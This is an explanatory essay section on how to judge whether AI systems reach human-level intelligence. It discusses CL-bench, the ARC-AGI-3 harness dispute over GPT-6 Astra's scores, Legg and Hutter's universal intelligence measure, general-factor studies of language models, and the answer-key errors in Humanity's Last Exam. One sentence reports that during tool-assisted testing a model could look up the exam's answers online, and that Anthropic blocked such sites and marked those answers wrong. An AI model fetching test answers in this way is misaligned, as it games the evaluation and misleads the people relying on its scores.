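Marking is also difficult in an unfamiliar language. No one on the team spoke Kalamang, so the team could not judge translations into it by hand. Some correct translations into English also lost marks. Kalamang has a pronoun that does not show gender, and translating it as "He/She" lowered a translation's score because the reference answer rendered the pronoun differently.

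### Learning from supplied documents

*CL-bench* (2026) tests the same ability on a wider range of material, with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents. Some tasks involve applying a system of rules or following a procedure, and others involve reasoning in an unfamiliar field or drawing conclusions from data. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), which studies the benchmark, reports that human experts wrote all the tasks and that the tasks require knowledge absent from models' training. The material for a task averages about 10,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and can reach 65,000.

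The best model in the original CL-bench evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so this figure does not measure what AI systems can do in late 2026. It also depends on how strictly examiners combine the marks. CL-bench has more than 31,000 marking criteria, about 17 per task. If a model had to meet all 17 to solve a task, and had an independent 92% chance of meeting each one, it would solve about 24% of tasks.

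Missing information does not seem to explain the failures. The later study traced 95.5% of the task requirements to the instructions or documents, which stated most of them outright. Only 0.4% of the requirements could not be derived from the material at all. Twelve methods for helping models learn from the documents gave only limited gains over supplying the full text.

To judge whether a score of 23.7% shows human-level learning, examiners would need scores from people who had studied the same documents and had no earlier knowledge of the subject. The experts who wrote the tasks wouldn't serve as a comparison, because they already knew the answers.

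### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's foundation instead removed the study material. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

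The organisers tried to make every game new. To compare two games, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two separate programs. If one existed, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea that knowing one task can shorten the description of another.

The scoring counts the cost of learning in actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, the level score is

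$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Time and computation between actions are free, so the budget in this test limits how much a player explores and not how much it thinks.

The baseline is the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level, which makes 100% a more demanding standard than it sounds. The organisers describe the games as fully solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. ARC-AGI-2 used the same minimum of two people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

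When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% by the foundation's revised figures. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a second score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

The two results come from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and records what happens. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compresses long histories instead of dropping the oldest parts.

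| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter, but on the Standard harness the score more than triples between low and maximum effort. A plausible reason is that the model has to use much of its reasoning to rediscover what it had already found, though this does not explain why it did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

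Comparing models requires results from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra's efficiency relative to people depends as much on the unit of measurement, actions or dollars, as on the harness. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. This is about 25 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

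### Where the learner ends and its tools begin

With a pass mark of 80%, GPT-6 Astra would fail on one harness and pass on the other. The examiners therefore have to decide whether the Provider Adapter is part of the learner or a tool that the learner uses during the examination.

OpenAI argued in July 2026 that a model's memory is part of the learner. On the public games, retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing its history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Few people would call a healthy memory a tool, and a person playing under these conditions would be like a patient with severe memory loss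 who relies on a notebook.

ARC Prize defended its common set-up by saying that using no provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between models fair, The Decoder reports. Another reason for the set-up is that outsiders cannot see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves. At launch, the foundation worried more about harnesses that contain human knowledge of the games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested these on other public games that the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

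Chollet's formula suggests judging a harness by whether it adds to the learner's prior knowledge, $P$. A harness with strategies for particular games does, because it contains part of the solution, $S$. A general memory contains nothing about the games when play begins, so it leaves $P$ unchanged and helps the learner make better use of its experience. On this view, the 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra with its normal memory, provided the adapter contains no hidden help with such games. Astra's training could still have included similar games, and neither harness controls for that.

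A less clear case is Astra's results in PRO-LONG, a harness in which ARC Prize also ran it and which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. It worked out those programs during the game, so they are part of what it learned, but the ability to run code was a tool. The human testers had no such tool and not even scratch paper. To compare people with Astra in this set-up, the examiners would have to offer people the same tools or, as ARC Prize does, report the result as the performance of the model and its tools together.

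The line between the learner and its tools also moves over time. The foundation's own paper notes that prompting models to reason step by step began as an outside technique, which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. Examiners who had banned it as a tool would soon have had to accept it as part of the learner.

### Why users might ignore the cost of learning

Someone who wants a contract checked has little reason to care how many contracts the system studied first. Chollet agrees that performance on a task is a perfectly appropriate measure if doing that task, as specified, is all anyone wants from the system.

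The economics of training strengthen the case. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school. A machine that needs a million solved papers to learn chemistry may be a poor learner and still do a chemist's work cheaply. OpenAI likewise recommends testing models with the settings its customers use, since the results then predict what those customers will get.

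People who take this view may not find ARC-AGI-3 very informative, whichever harness they prefer. A news report in EconoTimes (2026) notes that the two scores do not settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to economically valuable work. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The benchmark's games, unlike much of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

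How much practice a learner needs matters to users when the work changes. A learner that needs a million solved papers won't find them for a disease that doctors first described last month, a company's private procedures, or a statute that came into force yesterday. Practice can also be dangerous. A trainee surgeon who needed a thousand operations to learn a procedure would harm many more patients than one who needed fifty, even if both became equally good.

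Chollet's argument is therefore weakest for stable work with plenty of examples, where a buyer can learn nearly everything they need from the final score. It is much stronger against the claim that a pass shows human-level intelligence, because people expect an intelligent colleague to manage when the examples run out. Examiners can help people assess both suitability for stable work and intelligence by publishing the scores before and after study, along with the resources used for study.

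## From one domain to general ability

A pass on the learner task shows only that a machine has mastered the domain $D$. Teachers expect a pupil who comes top in physics to do fairly well in history too, but nobody expects the same of a calculator that gets every sum right. Anyone who wants to call the machine human-level in general therefore needs a reason to think that its ability extends beyond $D$. One possible reason is that some domains are so demanding that only a generally intelligent system could master them.

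### AI-complete problems

Researchers call a problem AI-complete if solving it would amount to creating general intelligence. *AI-Complete*, an Alignment Forum entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R, credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with the term, which she modelled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation. Computer scientists can quickly convert any problem in a large family, which includes many timetabling and packing problems, into any NP-complete one. A fast method for a single NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for the whole family.

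The entry also summarises a formal version by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. He starts by defining AI problems as those that can be solved by a "Human Oracle", in effect a person who answers on request.

| Class | Definition |
|---|---|
| AI-Complete | An AI problem into which an algorithm can convert any AI problem in polynomial time |
| AI-Hard | A problem whose solver would let a program solve some AI-Complete problem in polynomial time |
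| AI-Easy | A problem that a program could solve in polynomial time by consulting a solver for some AI problem |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Without this limit, the conversion could solve the original problem itself. For example, it could find the best move in a chess position by exhaustive search, then convert the position into a request to repeat that move.

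Turing's game is a plausible candidate for an AI-complete problem because other problems are easy to convert into it. A judge who wants to know about contract law or a chess position can type the question. Organic chemistry is a much less plausible candidate because nobody knows how to rewrite a contract dispute as a question about molecules whose answer would settle it. A perfect examination in chemistry could therefore be extremely hard without being AI-complete in Yampolskiy's sense.

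Most people use "AI-complete" more loosely, for problems too hard to solve without building general intelligence. Machine translation and computer vision are common examples. In this sense, calling a problem AI-complete is a prediction about how engineers will eventually solve it, and they may find another way.

### The perfect translator of mathematics books

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen doubts that any narrow problem is AI-complete. In his rough notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, he imagines that researchers have solved a standard problem perfectly and asks what else they could then do. A program that classified every image correctly might still be unable to outline the separate objects in one. A program that outlined them in still pictures might fail on video, where Nielsen has watched such programs lose and regain objects from one frame to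 the next.

Translation seems a better candidate. A translator of fiction has to follow allusions, wordplay and changes of mood over long stretches of text, and may have to work out what the author expected readers to think about the characters. Nielsen agrees that excellent translation requires an enormous amount of understanding. He then imagines a system that translates difficult mathematics books expertly, and he grants for the sake of argument that it understands the mathematics deeply.

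Even so, people could not necessarily use that understanding for anything else, a point Nielsen summarizes as "interface matters". They could not ask the system questions, and it might be unable to prove theorems, propose new ones or invent useful definitions. If asked in French for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, it would only translate the request into excellent English.

Engineers might be able to use transfer learning, adapting a system trained on one task to another. Nielsen accepts that this could make proving theorems much easier, but says engineers would have to show this in each case. He concludes that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete.

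This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the argument supports. The translator example shows that understanding could remain unusable, but not that it always would. If translating mathematics required following proofs, the people who built the translator would probably have learned a lot about building a theorem prover. But an examiner can only mark answers, so the translator's supposed understanding of proofs would earn no marks on a mathematics examination.

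Language models have a much wider interface than Nielsen's translator. They accept instructions in ordinary text, so an examiner can ask the same model for a translation, an explanation and a proof. This makes transfer easier to test but does not guarantee it. The models in the potemkin study could receive and answer every question, yet they often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly.

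### Geometry and chess

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which outscored thousands of high-school students on a geometry test, shows how a method can be excellent in one domain and useless in another. The program worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove to simpler statements that would establish it, and used a diagram to discard any statement that was false in the figure. This saves a great deal of searching in plane geometry, but it doesn't help with interpreting a contract, which has no diagram to check. A teacher could sensibly use the test to choose students for an advanced algebra class, but the program could not have begun the course despite its top score.

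The same thing happened many times. Feigenbaum recalls that Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat one of the best players in the United States a few years later. Engineers then built tens of thousands of expert systems, some of which performed at a world-class level, but all of them lacked breadth.

Deep Blue's skill at chess was equally narrow. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened. An examiner could run a simple first test of breadth by changing how one piece moves and letting both players practise. A machine that then played well would have shown that it could adapt to another kind of chess, but not that it could adapt to law or medicine.

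These programs show that outstanding performance in one difficult domain does not guarantee general ability. But people wrote each program for a particular domain, so their narrowness does not prove that a system trained on thousands of subjects at once is equally narrow.

### Requiring success everywhere

Examiners who tested every domain would not have to infer ability in one domain from ability in another. Legg and Hutter take this idea to its limit. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then make that range as wide as they think reasonable by including every environment that a computer could simulate.

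The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

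$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | The agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| $\mu$ | An environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward |
| $E$ | The set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ | The total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$ |
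| $K(\mu)$ | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ |
| $2^{-K(\mu)}$ | The weight of $\mu$, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |

An ordinary examination fits this framework. If an examination has $n$ items, the environment can present them one at a time and give a reward of $1/n$ for each correct answer. The agent's expected reward is then its expected score. Universal intelligence is in effect a weighted average over infinitely many such examinations, together with every game and practical task that a computer could simulate.

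Legg and Hutter cannot give all environments equal weight, for the same reason that examiners cannot give equal weight to all whole numbers. They give simpler environments more weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. They do this to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. An intelligence test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives those four numbers for $k$ = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Almost everyone answers 10, and the examiners mark it correct because "add two each time" is simpler.

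Under this measure, Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which action has led to the best rewards after each observation and usually repeats it.

Like Chollet's formula, $\Upsilon$ depends on a complexity that no program can compute in every case. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, one would have to try all the shorter ones. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which. Finding a short program proves that $K$ is no larger than that program's length, but a shorter one may still exist. There are also infinitely many environments, so a practical test could only try a sample.

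Legg and Hutter reply that they have proposed a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence have no significant pattern. Statisticians can check for many patterns but never for all of them. If they defined "random" as passing a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Defining human-level intelligence as passing a particular examination has the same weakness.

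### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. One such machine can imitate another with a translating program of fixed length, so changing machines changes $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine therefore hardly matters, but a change of only 20 bits can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

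Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any computable strategy, including doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that puts the strategy's intelligence score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

They prove this by choosing a machine on which a peculiar environment has a very short description, so that it gets most of the weight in the total score. In a simple example, the agent's first action brings either full reward for ever or none at all. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, an agent that makes the right first choice scores above 0.999 and one that makes the wrong choice scores below 0.001, however they perform elsewhere. One can favour doing nothing by choosing a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment in which any other behaviour ends all future rewards.

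The same method works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On a machine chosen to defeat it, AIXI's score can be almost zero.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and no sensible examiner would choose one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Allowing only machines that short programs can translate to and from some standard machine would limit the bias, but someone would then have to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter's measure tests every environment, so nobody has to choose which ones to include, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts, as examiners do in medicine.

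### Are people general?

If a machine had to do well in every computable environment to count as human-level, people might not meet that standard. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans would not score especially well on universal intelligence. Much of the brain processes sensory information, and it is unclear how people would cope with complex environments unrelated to sight, sound or touch.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that people are not general intelligences. By his definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. In 2020, programs could already estimate someone's age and sex, and whether they smoked, from a photograph of the back of the eye, which he thinks no unaided person could learn to do. He also quotes Chollet's example of the travelling salesperson problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of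 points. People do much worse when they have to find the longest route, worse even than a program that goes to the farthest remaining point each time.

Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut these fibres in an infant and inserted a device that permanently shuffled the signals. No information would be lost, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain is wired for neighbouring signals to come from neighbouring points. Some artificial neural networks don't depend on this arrangement and could learn equally well from shuffled pixels. LeCun's conclusion about the child is a well-informed guess, because nobody has tried the experiment.

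LeCun and his co-authors argue at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that people seem general only because they judge themselves on tasks that people can do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess by human standards, but ordinary computers can play much better. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather judge AI systems by how quickly they adapt to new tasks that matter.

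Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have very little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

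The disagreement is partly about what "could" means. A person with enough paper could work through a neural network's calculations by hand and say whether someone smokes. If the network needed a billion multiplications and each took ten seconds, the answer would take more than 300 years. Yampolskiy suggests treating a task as beyond people if learning it would take more than 120 years, his optimistic estimate of a human lifespan. By that standard, people are clearly specialised, though still far more general than Deep Blue, which could not have learned even draughts.

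Goldfeder and colleagues also reject universal intelligence as a goal for AI. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. But Legg and Hutter do not weight problems equally, so the theorem does not apply directly to their measure. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can devote almost none to each of infinitely many tasks. They overlook methods that serve many tasks. Once learned, the rules for carrying digits cover all $10^{200}$ of Levesque's sums.

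For the learner task, "every domain" should include only domains in which people can succeed, since a criterion for human-level intelligence would otherwise exclude the people who set the standard. *A Definition of AGI*, for instance, uses ten broad human abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues object that calling such a list "general" is inconsistent. They have a point about the word, but a system can be human-level without being able to do tasks that people cannot do.

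### The general factor in people

Testing even the domains open to people would be a huge undertaking. Examiners could save effort if scores in different domains correlated strongly enough for a few exams to predict scores on the rest.

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, up to a point. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, and is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if one predicts the other perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, give the average correlation between tests of different mental abilities as 0.45 to 0.50. A single number for each person, the general factor $g$, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores, which is a measure of how much they differ.

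A correlation of 0.5 between two tests supports only a modest prediction. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test, in the top 2 or 3%, has an expected score one standard deviation above average on the other. About one person in six scores higher than that. Teachers who expect the best physics pupil to do fairly well in history are right on average, but some of these pupils will be poor historians.

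Psychologists also disagree about the cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates psychometric $g$, a statistical pattern in scores, from psychological $g$, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. Only the pattern is well established. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without such a capacity. If every test draws on a large sample of small, independent mental processes, any two tests will share some, and this overlap is enough to make their scores correlate. In more recent theories, different abilities help one another develop during childhood.

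### The general factor in language models

Researchers can look for the same pattern in machines by treating each language model as a person and each benchmark as a test. An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, for example, did best at language modelling and were mediocre at the other two. The three abilities were distinct but far from independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. It also reports that the 2023 study covered only 29 models.

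The version of Ilić and Gignac's study published in *Intelligence* in 2024 used a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The four narrower factors they had predicted did not fit the data, so they settled on one, which combined knowledge and reading.

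Two later analyses also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer analyzed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | Tasks from one benchmark suite | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
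| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90%, or 77% after allowing for release date |

The studies used different tests and statistical methods, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Even so, overall ability seems to account for most of the differences among language models, and for a larger share than it does among people.

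A strong general factor does not imply high ability. The models in Ilić and Gignac's study averaged only 18% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations, whatever the scores. By that definition, a group of models could have general intelligence even if they all failed every examination, so the term has little to do with human-level ability.

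The factor may also have weakened. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component accounts for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. He connects the drop with the arrival of specialised reasoning models. But the later group contains only four models, and the first component for any four models must account for at least a third of the variance, even with random scores. Correlations also tend to shrink within a group of similar ability, just as height and weight are less closely linked among professional basketball players than among adults in general, because nearly all the players are tall.

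### Size, data and transfer

Differences in models' size and age explain some of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's score on the factor had a correlation of 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Extra parameters helped small models most. Krakauer allowed for age by comparing each model's score with the score predicted from its release date. After this adjustment, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so general progress over time accounts for part of the pattern but not most of it.

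The choice of tests probably matters too. Ilić and Gignac did not test spatial ability, memory span or processing speed, and accept that a narrow set of tests may have inflated their general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its 75% figure partly to a flaw in current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Developers train their models on much the same web text, and Krakauer notes that they also work to improve scores on known benchmarks. A developer that collects better data for mathematics will probably collect better data for law and medicine too. Ilić and Gignac could not test this explanation because they lacked the information they needed on enough models. They leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a model has acquired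 through training.

An imaginary example shows how far resources alone could go. Suppose each developer sells a bundle of separate programs, one per domain, which share no knowledge whatever. A bundle's score in domain $d$ is

$$s_{id} = b_i + \varepsilon_{id}$$

where $b_i$ depends on developer $i$'s budget and $\varepsilon_{id}$ is independent luck. If the variance of $b$ is three times that of $\varepsilon$, the scores in any two domains have a correlation of 0.75, and a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance. This matches the result for the 156 real models, although nothing in these bundles could transfer from one domain to another.

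A general factor describes differences between models, whereas transfer takes place within a single model. Pupils at well-funded schools may do better than others in both French and geography, but this does not mean their French lessons taught them geography. Among models of a familiar kind, a high score in one domain is still good evidence of high scores in others. It is much weaker evidence about a new kind of system or a model whose developers have concentrated on the examined domain.

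To find out whether a model transfers knowledge, researchers would have to change what it knows in one domain and test it in another. They could train one copy on organic chemistry and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then test both in biochemistry. If the copy trained on chemistry improved more, and the chemistry texts had not covered the biochemistry questions, it must have applied some of what it learned in chemistry to biochemistry. In the learner task, examiners could similarly test the learner before and after study in a neighbouring domain and a distant one, as well as in $D$, and compare its gains with those of students who had read the same book.

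## Two large examinations built for AI systems

An examiner who cannot assume that ability in one domain carries over to others can test many domains in one examination. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, have led two projects of this kind. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions so specialised that most people could answer hardly any. *A Definition of AGI* relies mainly on tasks that educated adults find easy, and covers memory, hearing and speed as well as knowledge.

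### Collecting questions that models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 specialists at more than 500 institutions. A $500,000 prize fund offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to write precise questions with short, known answers that a web search would not easily find. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and about one in seven includes an image.

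Before any human reviewer saw a question, the submission system put it to leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could also go forward if only one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

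Reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and the organisers made the final choice with the help of the best reviewers. According to Scale AI, the first public version had 3,000 questions. After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors and removed questions that models could easily answer by searching the web. The current version has 2,500 questions. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether a model has merely learned the public answers.

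### What the filter does to a score

Because of the filter, the exam is not a random sample of any subject. Suppose a subject contains 1,000 questions and the models in the filter can answer 800 of them. The exam can draw only on the other 200, so these models score about zero despite a universe score of 80%. A newer model that can answer the same 800 and half of the other 200 scores 50% on the exam, with a universe score of 90%. A model that can answer half of the 200 but only 400 of the 800 also scores 50% on the exam, but its universe score is 50%. Examiners would need some easier questions to tell these two models apart.

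Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the first scores were low partly by design. Models used to filter the questions still scored above zero because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. The filter also makes some comparisons unfair, because the organisers removed most of the questions that o1 could answer but did not filter with o3-mini, a later OpenAI model. On the questions without images, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 7.8%, and part of that gap may come from the filter.

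A less obvious effect is that filtering concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose a share $k$ of the submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, the models can answer a share $a$ of the sound questions, and no model repeats the key's mistakes. After filtering, the share of wrong keys is

$$k' = \frac{k}{k + (1-k)(1-a)}$$

If 3% of submissions have a wrong answer key and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones, about 13% of the surviving questions have a wrong key. Reviewers then have to find these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

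The balance of subjects also affects scores. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 without images, so a model that solved all of them and nothing else would score about 45%. o3-mini got 18.6% in mathematics but 5.2% in the humanities. If all eight groups of subjects counted equally, its score would fall from 13.4% to about 10%, and its lead over DeepSeek-R1 would shrink from 4.9 points to about 1.5.

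### Scores from 2025 to 2026

Some testers use all 2,500 questions, while others leave out those with images. Some also let the model search the web or run programs. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people often mix these results. It also claims that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the best score.

Two sets of results from 2026 show how much scores have risen. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* reports independent tests on the questions without images. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's own tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, apparently on the full set of questions.

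| Model | Tester | Questions | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Phan and colleagues, early 2025 | Full set | None | 8.0% |
| o1 | Phan and colleagues, early 2025 | Text only | None | 7.8% |
| o3-mini | Phan and colleagues, early 2025 | Text only | None | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis, August 2026 | Text only | None | 55.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, 2026 | Apparently full set | None | 56.8% |
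| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, 2026 | Apparently full set | Web search and code | 64.7% |

On the text-only questions, the best score without tools rose by about 42 points in a little over a year and a half. Tools added about 8 points to Mythos Preview's score. With tools, the model could also find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had evidently looked it up. Results from different testers are not strictly comparable, partly because Phan and colleagues used o3-mini to mark the answers and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6.

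Phan and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was. A model that is 90% confident in each of its answers should get about 90% of them right. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, which they call the calibration error, was 83% for o1, so o1 was usually sure of its wrong answers. By March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%. That is a clear improvement, but the model was still often sure of wrong answers.

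### Disputed answers

The organisers had experts check a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then checked another 200. They put the final rate of expert disagreement for the public set at 15.4%.

Another audit, by the research organisation FutureHouse, was much less favourable. FutureHouse used its own AI literature-search program and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the rest were correct depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

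Phan and colleagues responded with a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions that found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a crucial fact or a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and a checker could mistake the answer for a claim that the option is certainly true. Part of the difference between the audits therefore comes from how they counted errors, but even 18% is a high rate for an answer key.

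In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, these gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had such a fault. The team revised more than that, probably because they also corrected worked solutions and smaller defects.

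Zhai and colleagues used language models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, but human experts made the final decisions. Using models this way could make the new answer key too favourable to them if the experts were more likely to notice an error when several models agreed on another answer.

If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a candidate who answered every question correctly would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% would then mean that it was right on about two-thirds of the questions whose official answers are correct, assuming it never matched a wrong official answer. Phan and colleagues plan to correct the exam regularly in a version called HLE-Rolling.

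### What a high score would mean

Phan and colleagues do not present the exam as a definition of human-level intelligence. They write that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or 'artificial general intelligence.'" The exam consists of structured academic problems, whereas a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth solving. Reviewers had instructions to reject questions that asked for a proof or an explanation, because a computer could not mark the answers reliably.

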